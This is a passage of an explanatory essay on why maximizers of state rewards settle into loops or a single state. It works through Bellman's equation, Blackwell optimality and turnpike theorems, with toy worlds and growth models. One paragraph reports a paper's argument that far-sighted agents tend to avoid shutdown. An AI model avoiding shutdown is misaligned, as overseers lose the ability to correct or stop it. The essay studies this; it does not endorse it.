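# Stationary Optimal Policies and the Argument That a Maximizer of State Rewards Repeats One Best State

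## The fear of a repeated future, and the terms needed to test it

In decision theory, a *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in every situation. Under a *stationary* policy, the action depends only on the current situation, not on the date or the past. For a wide class of problems in which value is a sum of rewards over time, mathematicians have proved that at least one of the best policies is stationary. This result is relevant to the fear that, in the far future, a being able to arrange the world as it liked would find the best condition the world can be in and keep it there forever, or cycle through the same few good conditions.

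Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on artificial intelligence and human values, illustrated the fear with hypothetical aliens who have no *terminal* taste for novelty, meaning that they want new things only as a means to something else. These aliens might spend their civilization's whole existence playing the most exciting level of the most exciting video game they had found, while unconscious machines searched for a better one.

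*Value is Fragile* (Yudkowsky, 2009) makes the same point without the game. It describes a mind that has nearly every human value, lacking only boredom, and spends the rest of time "replaying a single highly optimized experience". This is now a standard example. The *complexity of value* page on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, uses it to illustrate the thesis that losing even a small part of what people care about could lead to results most of them would find unacceptable. The page compares this to dialling a phone number, where getting nine digits out of ten right does not connect the caller to someone 90% similar to the right person.

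Yudkowsky expects readers to object that no superintelligence would make so gross a mistake, and that boredom must be universal because it evolved for its usefulness. He replies that human boredom, which makes people seek a steady trickle of novelty for its own sake, is one particular product of evolution. A mind built differently would have no reason to count repetition as a mistake. He thinks most maximizers would explore only as far as efficiency required and then exploit the best option they had found.

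That argument draws on evolution and the economics of searching, and contains no theorem. The result about stationary policies seems to provide the theorem it lacks, but checking whether the result supports the argument requires a few terms.

### An endless holiday

A traveller lives on an island with three places to stay: a town, a beach and a mountain hut. One path joins the town to the beach and another joins the town to the hut, so going from the beach to the hut means spending a day in town on the way. Every morning, forever, the traveller either stays put or walks to a neighbouring place.

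A *state* is a description of the world at one step, complete enough to determine what each action will lead to. Here a step is a day, and the traveller's location is enough to describe the state if nothing else affects where the traveller can go. If being tired prevented the traveller from climbing to the hut, the state would also have to include tiredness, and "in town, rested" and "in town, tired" would be separate states. An *action* is a choice open to the agent (whoever or whatever makes the choices) in a given state. The two actions at the beach are staying and walking to town.

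The island is *finite*, because it has finitely many states and actions, and *deterministic*, because the same action in the same state always has the same result. *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes by Grand-Clément (2026), defines the more general standard model, the Markov decision process, which allows for chance by giving each possible next state a probability. A deterministic world is the special case where one next state has probability 1.

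A *reward on states* gives each state a number, which the agent collects at every step it spends there, whatever came before. If a day in town is worth 2, a day at the beach 6 and a day at the hut 12, the thousandth day in a row at the hut is still worth 12. *Acting under Uncertainty*, by Burgard, Karwath and colleagues, teaches with rewards of this kind, using an agent that moves about a small grid where one square is worth 1, another is worth −1, and every other square is worth −0.04 per visit. Grand-Clément's model is a little more general, since the reward may also depend on the action and the next state, but it still does not depend on anything that happened earlier.

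A stationary policy for the island fixes one choice for each place. For example, it might be to go to the hut from town, stay at the hut, and go to town from the beach. With three choices in town and two in each of the other places, there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 such policies. A *history-dependent* policy may use everything that has happened so far. Examples include "move on after three nights in the same place" and "go wherever I have been least often", and there are infinitely many more. A policy may also be *randomized*, which means that a random event, such as a coin toss, settles the choice. Policies in this report are deterministic unless they are called randomized.

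Comparing policies takes a single number for an endless run of days, and plain addition does not supply one: 2 a day for ever and 12 a day for ever both add up to infinity. *Discounting* gets round this. Choose a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, and multiply each reward by γ once for every step of delay. If s₀ is today's state, s₁ tomorrow's and so on, and r(s) is the reward for state s, the total is

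r(s₀) + γ r(s₁) + γ² r(s₂) + …

and a constant reward of r per day comes to r/(1 − γ), which is finite.

The choice of γ can change the plan. Suppose a traveller wakes at the beach with γ = 0.9. Staying there for ever is worth 6/0.1 = 60. Staying today, walking to town tomorrow and living at the hut from the day after is worth 6 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 120 = 105, so the traveller does better by accepting the dull day in town. With γ = 0.3 the same two plans are worth about 8.6 and 8.1, and the traveller never leaves the beach. The plans are worth the same at γ = 0.4. The traveller is more patient the closer γ is to 1, and when γ is near 0, little beyond today counts.

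The other common measure is the *long-run average*, which is the limit of the total reward divided by the number of steps as the number of steps grows without end. Delay does not lower this average, so a traveller who spends a thousand days in town before climbing to the hut for good still has an average of 12.

A *fixed point* is a state that a path never leaves once it arrives. Under the three signposts, the traveller's path has one at the hut. A fixed point must be a *state that can be held*, one with an action that keeps the agent in it. (*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) calls this a "1-cycle state".) Now suppose a warden forbids anyone to stay at the hut two nights running. The only action there is to go down to town, and the traveller gets the best long-run average by alternating between town and hut, which gives 7 a day, against 6 for staying at the beach. A *cycle* is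 a finite list of states that the path visits in the same order for ever, and its *period* is its length. The traveller's best path is then a cycle of period 2, while a fixed point is a cycle of period 1.

### The argument in six premises

With these terms the fear becomes an argument whose steps one can check separately.

1. The value of a future is a sum over time of rewards on states, either discounted or averaged over the long run.
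2. The rules of the world do not change, and there is no last step.
3. So some best policy is stationary.
4. In a finite deterministic world, a stationary policy ends in a cycle.
5. If the agent can reach the best state and hold it, and is patient enough, the cycle is that one state.
6. Such a future is flat, and that is bad.

The sum in premise 1 is an established way to value a sequence of states. Burgard and colleagues teach that a stationary system allows only two such ways, plain addition and discounted addition. The premise excludes any value that belongs to the sequence as a whole rather than to individual states, such as the value of a day being different from the day before.

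Premise 2 is that the rules never change and there is no last step. Unchanging rules mean that the paths never wash away and that a day at the hut is worth 12 on every date. The absence of a last step matters just as much, because if the holiday had an end, the best choice at the beach would depend on how many days were left. With two days left, a traveller at the beach should set off, because a day in town and a day at the hut are worth 14 together, while two more days at the beach are worth 12. With one day left, the traveller should stay, because a day at the beach is worth 6 and a day in town is worth 2, so no single signpost at the beach could be right on both dates. Burgard and colleagues make the general point that the best policy depends on how long the horizon is when it is finite, and only on the current state when it is infinite.

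The "so" in premise 3 is justified because, when the agent has the same endless future available each time it reaches a state, neither the date nor the past gives it a reason to choose differently there. Grand-Clément proves the result for discounted rewards in worlds with finitely many states and actions, including worlds with chance. *Asymptotically Optimal Policies for Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives the corresponding result for the long-run average, that some stationary deterministic policy does at least as well as any history-dependent policy from every starting state.

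The theorem guarantees that some optimal plan is repetitive, but not that every optimal plan is. Grand-Clément warns against speaking of "the" optimal policy, because history-dependent policies can be optimal too. If the hut had two equally good rooms and a guest could choose freely between them each night, a guest who swapped rooms on a whim would do exactly as well as one who always kept the same room.

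Premise 4 depends on there being finitely many states. A path through them must eventually return to a state it has visited, and a stationary policy then makes the same choice as before. Tranos and Proutiere (2021), in *Regret Analysis in Deterministic Reinforcement Learning*, treat such a world as a graph, with states as points and actions as arrows between them. A stationary deterministic policy keeps one arrow out of each point, so following the arrows from any start leads into a cycle. The policy's long-run average is the mean reward around that cycle. On the island under the warden's rule, this average is (2 + 12)/2 = 7, and what the traveller did before entering the cycle doesn't affect it.

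Premise 5 needs its conditions because each of them can fail. Under the warden's rule, the hut is still the best state, but the traveller cannot stay there indefinitely. Without the warden, a traveller at the beach whose γ is below 0.4 settles for a worse state that is closer. If there were no path to the hut, its reward of 12 a day would not affect anyone's choice. When the traveller can reach the best state and stay there, the stationary policy with the highest long-run average does so, because any cycle that includes a worse state has a lower mean.

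A repeated future can be flat or looping. In a *flat* future, one state lasts for ever, as when the traveller never leaves the hut. In a *looping* future, two or more states repeat in a cycle, as when the traveller keeps going up and down the mountain. Premise 4 alone establishes only a loop, and premise 5 is needed to show that the future is flat. Whether a given future counts as flat or looping can depend on the length of a step. If a step is a second, Yudkowsky's aliens are in a loop, since playing a level takes them through thousands of different states before it starts again. If a step is one whole playing of the level, their future is flat. Someone might well dread an eternity in a single unchanging moment but feel differently about a loop, particularly a long one.

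Premises 1 to 5 are mathematical. Premises 1 and 2 define a type of problem, and we can check whether premises 3, 4 and 5 hold for it without any opinion about repetition. Premise 6 is about value, and it needs a standard other than the sum in premise 1, because by that sum the traveller who stays at the hut forever has the best holiday possible on the island. Yudkowsky's standard is human value. The mind that replays one experience gets what it wants, but people who imagine its future find it dull.

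## A small world the agent controls: why a best plan ends in a loop

When the world is finite and deterministic, there are short proofs that some best policy is stationary (premise 3) and that a stationary policy ends in a cycle (premise 4). A world with three places is enough to illustrate both proofs.

The Garden is worth 6 a day, and an agent there can stay or climb to the Summit. The Summit is worth 10, but the agent cannot stay overnight and has to go down to the Valley. The Valley is worth 1, and from it the agent can climb to the Summit or walk to the Garden. With two choices in the Garden, one at the Summit and two in the Valley, there are four stationary policies.

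It isn't obvious which of them is best. Alternating between Summit and Valley averages 5.5 a day, a little less than staying in the Garden. But an agent who leaves the Garden gets the 10 before the 1, and discounting gives the earlier reward more weight.

### Bellman's equation

The mathematician Richard Bellman worked out the standard method in the early 1950s. In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, Bellman (1954) pointed out that an agent only needs to know what to do in its current state, because it can ask the same question again in the next one. Listing every possible sequence of decisions and comparing the totals would also work in principle, but it requires far more information than anyone needs. His *principle of optimality* is that, whatever the first decision was, the rest of an optimal policy must be optimal from the state that decision led to.

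Write v(s) for the largest discounted total the agent can get when it starts in state s. By Bellman's principle, this is today's reward plus γ times the largest v among the states the agent can move to. For the three places, that gives three equations:

v(Garden) = 6 + γ × max{v(Garden), v(Summit)}

v(Summit) = 10 + γ × v(Valley)

v(Valley) = 1 + γ × max{v(Summit), v(Garden)}

The unknown values appear on both sides of these equations, so there could be no solution or several. There is exactly one when γ is below 1. Without discounting (γ = 1) there is none, because v(Garden) would have to be at least 6 more than itself.

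To see why, suppose we put two sets of three guesses into the right-hand sides, and the sets differ by at most d in any state. Then the largest value reachable from a given state also differs by at most d, and the equations multiply that value by γ, so the resulting sets differ by at most γd. There can't be two different solutions, because this step would have to leave both unchanged while shrinking the gap between them. A solution does exist, because if we keep putting the results back into the equations, each change is at most γ times the one before, so the numbers converge.

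With γ = 0.5 and a first guess of zero everywhere, this happens quickly:

| Round | Garden | Summit | Valley | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| 1 | 6 | 10 | 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 11 | 10.5 | 6 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 13 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 12.5 | 13.25 | 7.5 | 0.75 |
| Solution | 13 | 14 | 8 | 0 |

Each row also gives the most the agent could collect if the world ended after that many days. As on the island, a last day can change the best choice. If three days are left, an agent in the Garden should stay there tomorrow, because staying is worth 11 and leaving is worth 10.5. If there is no last day, it should leave at once, because leaving is worth 14 and staying is worth 13.

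The same argument works in worlds with chance, where the agent averages over the possible next states, since averaging cannot widen a gap. Szepesvari (2024) presents this general version in lecture slides, using Banach's fixed point theorem. By that theorem, any operation that shrinks all distances by a fixed factor has exactly one fixed point, and repeating the operation leads there from any start. (A fixed point of an operation is an input that the operation leaves unchanged, here a set of values. A fixed point of a path, as defined earlier, is a state.)

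### Why remembering the past does not help

So far v is only the solution of some equations. We now show that no policy of any kind can collect more than v, and that a stationary policy collects exactly v.

Let the agent follow any path s₀, s₁, s₂, … that the world allows. Since v(s₀) takes the largest value within reach, it is at least what the agent gets by moving to s₁:

v(s₀) ≥ r(s₀) + γ v(s₁)

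The same is true of v(s₁), v(s₂) and so on. Substituting each into the one before gives, after n steps,

v(s₀) ≥ r(s₀) + γ r(s₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹ r(sₙ₋₁) + γⁿ v(sₙ)

There are finitely many states, so v(sₙ) is bounded, and γⁿ goes to zero as n grows. The last term therefore also goes to zero, and the total reward along the path is at most v(s₀).

This argument holds however the agent chooses its path, even if each choice depends on its entire history. If the agent chooses randomly, its expected total is an average over paths that are each worth at most v(s₀), so the expected total is also at most v(s₀).

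If the agent always moves to the state with the largest v, every "at least" in the argument becomes "equals", and the agent collects exactly v(s₀). This rule depends only on the agent's current state, so it is a stationary policy, and it is optimal from every starting state. The lecture notes *MDP Basics* call the general form of this result the fundamental theorem of Markov decision processes, and conclude that searching through history-dependent policies is unnecessary.

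The practice of searching only among stationary policies came before the proof that one of them can be best. Ronald Howard's 1960 book introduced *policy iteration*, which searches this way. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a handbook on the subject, Feinberg and Shwartz date the subject's systematic study from that book. Ogawara (1964), in *A Note on Discrete Markovian Decision Processes*, remarked that Howard and the statistician David Blackwell both seemed to assume that a best policy repeats the same decision rule. He added that for discounted rewards this follows easily from theorems of Blackwell's. According to the abstracts collected by Celebratio Mathematica, Blackwell proved in 1970 that if an optimal policy exists, a stationary optimal policy exists. The condition matters in infinite worlds, where there may be no best policy.

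We can apply Howard's method to the three places with γ = 0.9, starting from the policy of always heading for the Summit. Its values are about 57.6 in the Garden, 57.4 at the Summit and 52.6 in the Valley. The Garden has a slightly higher value than the Summit, so the agent should stay in the Garden if it is there and walk there from the Valley. The values of this second policy are 60, 59.5 and 55. The Garden still has a higher value than the Summit, so the policy does not change again. Its values now solve Bellman's equation, which makes it optimal.

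### Settling in the Garden, or circling

The general answer for the three places takes a few lines of algebra. Staying in the Garden forever is worth 6/(1 − γ). Circling between Summit and Valley, starting at the Summit, is worth

10 + γ + 10γ² + γ³ + … = (10 + γ)/(1 − γ²)

An agent in the Garden or the Valley can go to either the Garden or the Summit tomorrow, so it is enough to compare these two totals. The first minus the second is (5γ − 4)/(1 − γ²), which is positive when γ is above 0.8 and negative when it is below.

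An agent with γ above 0.8 therefore settles in the Garden. If it starts at the Summit, it goes down to the Valley, walks to the Garden and never climbs again. An agent with γ below 0.8 goes up and down forever, even if it starts in the Garden and could have stayed. The impatient agent therefore has the more varied future. It accepts a long-run average of 5.5 instead of 6 because, each time it can climb, the reward of 10 is one day away and the bad day is two days away.

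Both futures are repetitive, as premise 4 requires. Suppose a world has N states. A path of N moves lists N + 1 states, counting the first, so by the *pigeonhole principle* at least one state must appear twice. Under a stationary policy, everything between the two visits then repeats forever. The path might begin with states the agent never revisits, such as the Summit and the Valley for a patient agent who starts high up, but these and the cycle together contain at most N different states.

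Ortner points out in *Online Regret Bounds for Markov Decision Processes with Deterministic Transitions* that one policy can contain several cycles, and that the starting state determines which one the agent ends up in. For example, an agent that follows the rule "stay in the Garden, climb in the Valley" will remain in the Garden if it starts there, but will circle forever if it starts anywhere else.

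### The best long-run average

Bellman's equation with γ = 1 has no solution here, so the long-run average case needs a different proof. That proof relies on the fact, which Righini uses in *The minimum mean cycle problem*, that every walk through a network consists of a path without repeats and possibly some cycles.

An agent might spend nine days in the order Garden, Garden, Summit, Valley, Summit, Valley, Garden, Summit, Valley. We read the list from the left, and whenever we reach a place that is already on it, we cut the days from its earlier appearance up to the day before the new one. The first cut removes one day in the Garden, worth 6. The second removes a Summit and a Valley, worth 11 over two days. The third removes a Garden, a Summit and a Valley, worth 17 over three days. That leaves Garden, Summit, Valley, with no repeats.

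Each piece cut out is a *simple* cycle, one that visits no state twice before it closes. This world has only three of them. Staying in the Garden averages 6 a day, circling between Summit and Valley averages 5.5, and going round all three places averages 17/3, or about 5.67. So every piece averages at most 6 a day. At most three days are left over, and each can exceed 6 by at most 4. Whatever the agent does, its total after n days is therefore at most 6n + 12, and its average is at most 6 + 12/n, which approaches 6 as n grows.

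The same reasoning works in any finite deterministic world. The leftover path never has more than N states, so its effect on the average vanishes as the run gets longer, and no policy can have a higher long-run average reward than the best simple cycle the agent can reach. A stationary policy can match that average by going to the cycle and repeating it forever.

This turns the search for a best policy into a problem about networks. Karp (1978) gave an efficient method for finding the cycle with the lowest mean, and changing the sign of every reward makes it find the highest. Its running time is proportional to the number of states times the number of actions, according to Ortner, although the number of cycles can grow exponentially with the number of states.

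Repeating Bellman's calculation without the discount also finds a best cycle. Madani (2002) proved in *Polynomial Value Iteration Algorithms for Deterministic MDPs* that this takes at most on the order of N² rounds. Finding the right path to the cycle from states outside it can take far longer, especially if another path starts with a large reward but leads somewhere slightly worse.

### How patient is patient enough?

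In the three-place world, a discounting agent also gets the best long-run average if its discount factor γ is above 0.8. Every finite world has such a threshold. Blackwell's 1962 paper treated the undiscounted problem as the limit of discounted ones as γ approaches 1, and a policy that stays optimal for every γ close enough to 1 is now called *Blackwell optimal*. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs via the Blackwell Discount Factor* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) uses the term "Blackwell discount factor" for a value of γ above which every discounted-optimal policy is Blackwell optimal.

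Their proof that it exists starts from a standard argument, of which the algebra above is a small case. For any two stationary policies and any starting state, the difference between their values is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so it is zero either everywhere or at only finitely many points. In the three-place world, (5γ − 4)/(1 − γ²) is zero only at 0.8. Because there are finitely many stationary policies and finitely many states, there is a last point below 1 at which any two policies swap rank, and the ranking stays fixed between that point and 1.

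The threshold for γ can be very close to 1, though. Suppose an agent can stay in a state worth 6 a day, or spend a thousand days with no reward to reach a state worth 10 a day forever. The trip is worth making only if γ¹⁰⁰⁰ is above 0.6, so γ must be above about 0.9995.

Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, report a general bound from earlier work. In a deterministic world with n states and whole-number rewards between −W and W, a discounted-optimal policy also has the best long-run average reward once 1/(1 − γ) is above 8Wn³. For the three places, this bound is 2,160, or a γ of about 0.9995. That is well above the actual threshold of 0.8 because the bound has to cover the worst world of that size.

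Blackwell optimality can require even more patience. An agent past the first limit ends up on a best cycle, but it might take a different route there from the one an even more patient agent would choose. Allamigeon and colleagues describe deterministic worlds in which 1/(1 − γ) must grow faster than any fixed power of n to rule out such differences. So whether an agent is "patient enough" for premise 5 depends partly on the world. A discount factor high enough for three places could be far too low for a civilization with a great many possible conditions, and its planners might then settle for a nearby loop when a better one is further off.

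### When the best place is one the agent can hold

Small changes to the three places can change whether the agent's best plan is to stay in one place or to loop. If the Valley is worth 4 instead of 1, circling averages 7 a day and beats staying in the Garden at every discount factor, so the agent circles forever. Staying would win only if 6(1 + γ) were more than 10 + 4γ, which is impossible because γ would have to be above 2.

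If the Valley is worth 1 again and a shelter on the Summit lets the agent stay there, the agent climbs at once from the Garden or the Valley and never comes down. Once on the Summit, it gets 10 every day, the highest reward in this world. This constant reward is the flat future of premise 5.

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* illustrates the general point with a small diagram in which an agent can stay in either of two neighbouring states or alternate between them. Whatever the rewards, alternating is never the single best plan. If one state is worth more, the agent does best to go there and stay, and if they are worth the same, alternating only ties with staying.

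The reasoning extends to longer loops. If the agent can hold the best state in a loop, stopping there is at least as good as going round again, because every later day is worth at least as much. So a loop of two or more states can be strictly best only if the agent can't hold the loop's best state. In the original world, the impatient agent keeps moving because the Summit has no shelter, and it would stop there if someone built one. This is not very encouraging for anyone who hopes that an optimized future would keep moving, since a being with great control over the world could presumably hold most of the states it liked.

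It is much harder to predict which state the agent would stay in. Corollary 6.14 of *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* covers Blackwell-optimal agents that can reach at least two states where they could stay forever. Whichever of these states we name in advance, for "most" rewards the agent does not end up staying there.

"Most" here refers to a count of the ways to assign rewards to states. Suppose the agent can stay in any of the three places, and we assign the rewards 6, 10 and 1 to them in every possible way. The far-sighted agent always goes to the place with the 10 and stays there, so it ends in the Garden in two of the six assignments and somewhere else in four. The corollary generalizes this count. For any list of rewards, at least as many assignments send the agent elsewhere as send it to a given state. If there is a third state where the agent can stay, then for some lists a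 strict majority of assignments send it elsewhere, as in the example.

The count gives equal weight to every way of assigning rewards to states, but the paper notes that some rewards may be more likely than others in practice. People who design an agent don't assign its rewards at random. The corollary also concerns only where the agent stays, so it doesn't rule out passing through a state on the way to another. In the paper's example, a robot that tends not to stay forever at one spot in the middle of a room may still cross that spot.

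Some states, however, have no exit, so an agent that enters one stays there. In Pac-Man, a player who moves straight into a ghost gets only the "game over" screen, while other directions lead to thousands of possible endings. A far-sighted player therefore avoids dying immediately under most ways of assigning rewards to states. The paper argues from such cases that far-sighted agents would tend to avoid being shut down.

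A map of the world without the rewards is thus enough to predict that some best policy ends in a loop, and often that the loop could be a single state, but it gives almost no information about which one. Yudkowsky's aliens and their video game are an example of such a loop, though the mathematics gives no reason to expect a game in particular.

### Ties, rare excursions and long loops

When γ is exactly 0.8 in the original world, the Garden and the Summit are both worth 30 and the Valley is worth 25, so wherever the agent has a choice, both options are equally good. Every policy is therefore optimal, including all four stationary ones. For example, the agent could spend one day in the Garden before a trip over the Summit and through the Valley, then two days before the next trip, then three, and so on. This path never settles into a cycle, yet it is worth as much as staying in the Garden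 forever.

Bellman had already noted that the best value is unique but that more than one policy may achieve it. Such ties can even keep a calculation from settling on one policy. Madani mentions worlds with several best cycles in which the preferred move in some states never stops changing.

Under discounting, the agent has no such freedom without ties. If each state on its best path has only one maximizing move, any other move makes one of the inequalities in the proof strict, and the agent loses value that no later move can recover. So at any γ other than 0.8, every optimal policy in the original world follows the same path from a given start. Exact ties are a coincidence when each state has its own unrelated reward, but they become common if many states share the same reward.

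An agent maximizing its long-run average has much more freedom to vary its path. Each trip from the Garden over the Summit and through the Valley replaces two days worth 12 with two days worth 11, so it lowers the total reward by 1. An agent that makes the trip after 10 days, again after 100, again after 1,000 and so on will make infinitely many trips, and its average is still 6. Ortner has a similar case with two equally good states, where moving between them earns nothing. A learner that switches every third step loses a third of its average reward, but Ortner's own method switches more and more rarely and loses almost nothing per step in the long run. An agent can therefore achieve the best long-run average without settling into a permanent loop, though this is arguably not much of an escape from repetition, since the share of days spent on excursions shrinks to zero.

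The loop could also be very long, because the proof shows only that its period is at most N, the number of possible complete descriptions of the world. A panel of 300 lights, each on or off, already has 2³⁰⁰ states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. An observer inside the world would not recognize a cycle through even a small fraction of that many states as a cycle.

Concluding that the loop is short requires a further reason. If the agent can stay in a best state, the loop can have a period of 1. Scarce good states also limit the loop's length. A simple cycle visits each of its states once per round, so the mean reward of a cycle with n states can't exceed the average of the n best rewards in the world. If a thousand states are worth 10 and all the others are worth nothing, any loop that averages more than 5 a day has fewer than 2,000 states. If good states are plentiful, this argument puts no useful limit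 on the length. In a world with infinitely many states, the pigeonhole step fails because the agent might never have to return to a state.

### What chance changes

In a world with chance, some best policy is still stationary, but the path it produces usually doesn't repeat exactly. Suppose snow has a 50% chance each night of blocking the way down from the Summit, and the agent then has to spend another day there. Everything else is as it was at the start, with the Valley worth 1. A visit to the Summit now lasts two days on average, so circling brings in an average of 21 for every three days, or 7 a day. The agent prefers circling to the Garden at every discount factor.

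The agent's stays at the Summit might last one day, then three, then one, then two, and with probability 1 the sequence never becomes periodic. However, the share of time the agent spends in each place approaches two thirds at the Summit and one third in the Valley. Feinberg and Shwartz state that such long-run frequencies exist under any stationary policy. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* uses these frequencies instead of cycles when it extends its results to worlds with chance.

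All the variety in this future comes from the weather. The agent still climbs every time it is in the Valley.

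## A planned economy: patient planners settle, impatient ones may cycle

The proof that a best plan ends in a loop requires a finite number of states, so it doesn't apply to a country's stock of factories and tools, which can take any value in a range. Economists found that the best plan for a country still often settles into a single unchanging state. Their argument depends on the shape of the reward function instead.

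In the *optimal growth model*, a planner decides each period how much of the economy's output people consume and how much goes into *capital*, the equipment and materials that produce the next period's output. The state is the capital stock k. Once the planner has chosen next period's stock k′, people consume the rest, so the reward is a function U(k, k′) and the planner maximizes

U(k₀, k₁) + γ U(k₁, k₂) + γ² U(k₂, k₃) + …

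This reward depends on a move between two states rather than on a single state, a small departure from premise 1. But it depends on nothing earlier than today's stock, so Bellman's argument still works and at least one best policy is stationary. (If past consumption shaped tastes, the state would have to include more than the stock.) Capital also stays within bounds in this section's economies.

Grüne (2021), in *Dissipativity and optimal control*, gives the example of a company in which an investment of k returns 5k^0.34 one period later. The owner consumes whatever is not reinvested, and consuming c gives utility log c. If the owner discounts future utility by a factor γ per period, Bellman's equation has a solution of the form a + b log k, and the best rule is to reinvest a share 0.34γ of every return. With γ = 0.9 and an initial investment of 0.1, investment rises to 0.70, 1.35, 1.70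 and 1.83, and approaches 1.90 without reaching it. With γ = 0.5, the owner is less patient and ends up poorer, but investment still settles, approaching 0.78.

### Why smoothing pays

Utility is *concave* when each extra unit of consumption adds less than the one before. With logarithmic utility, for example, consuming 4 in one period and 6 in the next gives log 4 + log 6 = log 24, while consuming 5 in both gives log 25, so the even split is better.

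Averaging the moves in a cycle shows why a planner who doesn't discount has no reason to cycle. Suppose the capital stock follows a cycle k₁, k₂, …, k_P, with moves (k₁, k₂), (k₂, k₃), …, (k_P, k₁). Every stock appears once as a starting point and once as a destination, so both have the same average, m, and the average move is (m, m), which means holding the stock at m. This is possible if the possible moves form a *convex* set, meaning that a mixture of two possible moves is also possible. If the utility of a move, U, is also concave, then U(m, m) is at least the average utility around the cycle, so holding the stock at m is at least as good as cycling, and strictly better if U is strictly concave.

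A long path that never repeats does no better. After n steps, the average starting stock and the average destination differ by only (kₙ − k₀)/n, so the average move is almost a steady state.

This argument depends on halfway points, which the Garden world lacks. An agent there can't stay midway between the Summit and the Valley and collect a midway reward, so circling was the best plan once the Valley was worth 4.

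Discounting also breaks the argument. In a cycle between two stocks, a planner gives the first move a weight of 1 and the second a weight of γ. The weighted average of the starting stocks is (k₁ + γk₂)/(1 + γ), and that of the destinations is (k₂ + γk₁)/(1 + γ). These are equal only if k₁ = k₂ or γ = 1, so with discounting the average move around the cycle is no longer a steady state. The difference shrinks as γ approaches 1, so a patient planner plausibly settles if utility is curved enough to outweigh the difference.

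### From Ramsey to the turnpike theorems

In 1928, the mathematician Frank Ramsey asked how much of its income a nation should save. He thought it "ethically indefensible" to discount later enjoyments, so he needed a way to compare infinite totals. He chose to minimize the sum of each year's shortfall from "bliss", the best attainable level of enjoyment.

David Gale did something similar in 1967 for economies with many goods, using the best steady state as the standard of comparison. If utility is strictly concave, a path that stays away from that state keeps accumulating losses relative to it, so any path whose total loss is finite must converge to it. William Brock proved in 1970 that a best path exists, in the sense that no other path's cumulative utility eventually stays above its own by at least a fixed amount. Lionel McKenzie extended the theory to economies where utility isn't strictly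 concave and to ones whose tastes and techniques change over time.

Results of this kind are called *turnpike theorems*, after a comparison that Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow made in the 1950s. On a long enough journey, a driver does best to detour to the highway, or turnpike, stay on it for most of the trip, and leave it near the destination.

For planners who discount, José Scheinkman proved a turnpike theorem in 1976. Suppose that

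- the possible moves form a closed, bounded and convex set;
- U is smooth and strictly concave, with real curvature at the best steady state;
- that steady state lies inside the set of possible moves and not on its edge;
- the economy can reach it from its initial stock.

Then, for every γ below 1 and close enough to it, all best paths converge to the same steady state. This steady state depends on γ and approaches the best steady state as γ approaches 1.

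This supports premise 5 in a setting where premise 4 has no counting argument behind it. The future becomes flat, at least in the limit, but the planner settles on the best state the economy can sustain rather than the best single period available. At a stock of 2.23, Grüne's company returns 6.57 per period. The owner could consume all of it once, but only 4.34 every period.

As in finite worlds, how much patience is enough depends on the economy.

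### The last day, and the last day that never comes

Many turnpike theorems concern plans with a last step. Grüne's *turnpike property* requires that, for any small distance from the steady state, the number of steps a best plan spends farther away than that stays below some bound, which must be the same for every horizon length.

Suppose an agent starts in the Garden and plans for 100 steps without discounting. The best plan is to spend 99 steps in the Garden and the last on the Summit, for a total of 99 × 6 + 10 = 604. Leaving earlier to finish with Summit, Valley, Summit gives 603. With a horizon of a million steps, the agent would still spend only the last one outside the Garden. An agent that starts on the Summit must first get to the Garden, so it spends three steps outside the Garden in total.

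The last step increases the agent's total reward because the plan ends before the agent would lose reward by going back. The same pattern appears in Grüne's example of a company. Without discounting, the owner reinvests about 34% of each return for most of the plan, then 33.1%, 31.3% and 25.4% in the three periods before the last, and consumes everything in the last period.

Engineers often use *model predictive control*, in which a controller plans a fixed number of steps ahead, carries out only the first action, and then plans again. In the Garden world, a controller that considers only today and tomorrow leaves the Garden at once, because 6 + 10 is more than 6 + 6. From the Valley it climbs again, because 1 + 10 is more than 1 + 6, so it cycles forever and averages 5.5. A controller that considers three days stays in the Garden, because it always plans the climb for the last day and postpones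 it each time it replans. Grüne describes conditions under which such controllers end up near the best steady state, and closer to it the further ahead they plan.

### Economies in which the best plan cycles

Samuelson reported an example by Martin Weitzman in 1973 in which the best plan is a cycle of two periods. The capital stock lies between 0 and 1, and the utility function is

U(k, k′) = √(k(1 − k′)).

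Suppose a village has one unit of labour a year, which the villagers divide between baking bread for this year and pressing grapes for next year's wine. This year's wine is k, the labour put into next year's wine is k′, and this year's bread is 1 − k′.

Pressing a few more grapes costs the village some bread this year and brings it more wine next year. On a best path, the loss and the discounted gain balance, which gives

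kₜ₋₁kₜ = γ²(1 − kₜ)(1 − kₜ₊₁).

Because U is concave, a path between 0 and 1 that meets this condition every year is a best path. Holding k at γ/(1 + γ) meets it, and so does alternating between any two stocks a and b with ab = γ²(1 − a)(1 − b).

With γ = 0.5, for example, a village that starts with 0.5 of wine does best to alternate between 0.5 and 0.2, which gives a discounted total of about 1.054. Moving to the steady state of 1/3 and staying there gives 1.049, and staying at 0.5 gives 1. Like the impatient agent in the Garden, the village leaves the steady state with the highest utility per year. Staying at 0.5 yields 0.5 per year, while the cycle averages about 0.474.

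The villagers alternate because wine makes bread more valuable. In a year with plenty of wine, they put their labour into bread, so the next year has little wine. Bread is then worth less to them, so they go back to making wine.

More patience doesn't end this cycle. With γ = 0.99, a village that starts at 0.8 alternates between 0.8 and about 0.197. The critical discount factor is 1, so the village prefers the cycle unless it doesn't discount at all, in which case the cycle ties with the best steady state. The turnpike theorem doesn't apply because utility isn't strictly concave. Doubling both wine and bread doubles utility, so utility has no curvature in that direction and smoothing along it brings no gain.

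With strict concavity, the critical value falls below 1. If utility is k^0.6(1 − k′)^0.3, the village settles whenever γ is above 0.25 and cycles when it is below. For example, at γ = 0.2 its stock ends up alternating between about 0.05 and 0.76.

W. R. S. Sutherland had published an example with a strictly concave utility in 1970:

U(k, k′) = 43k − 9k² − 11kk′ − 4k′².

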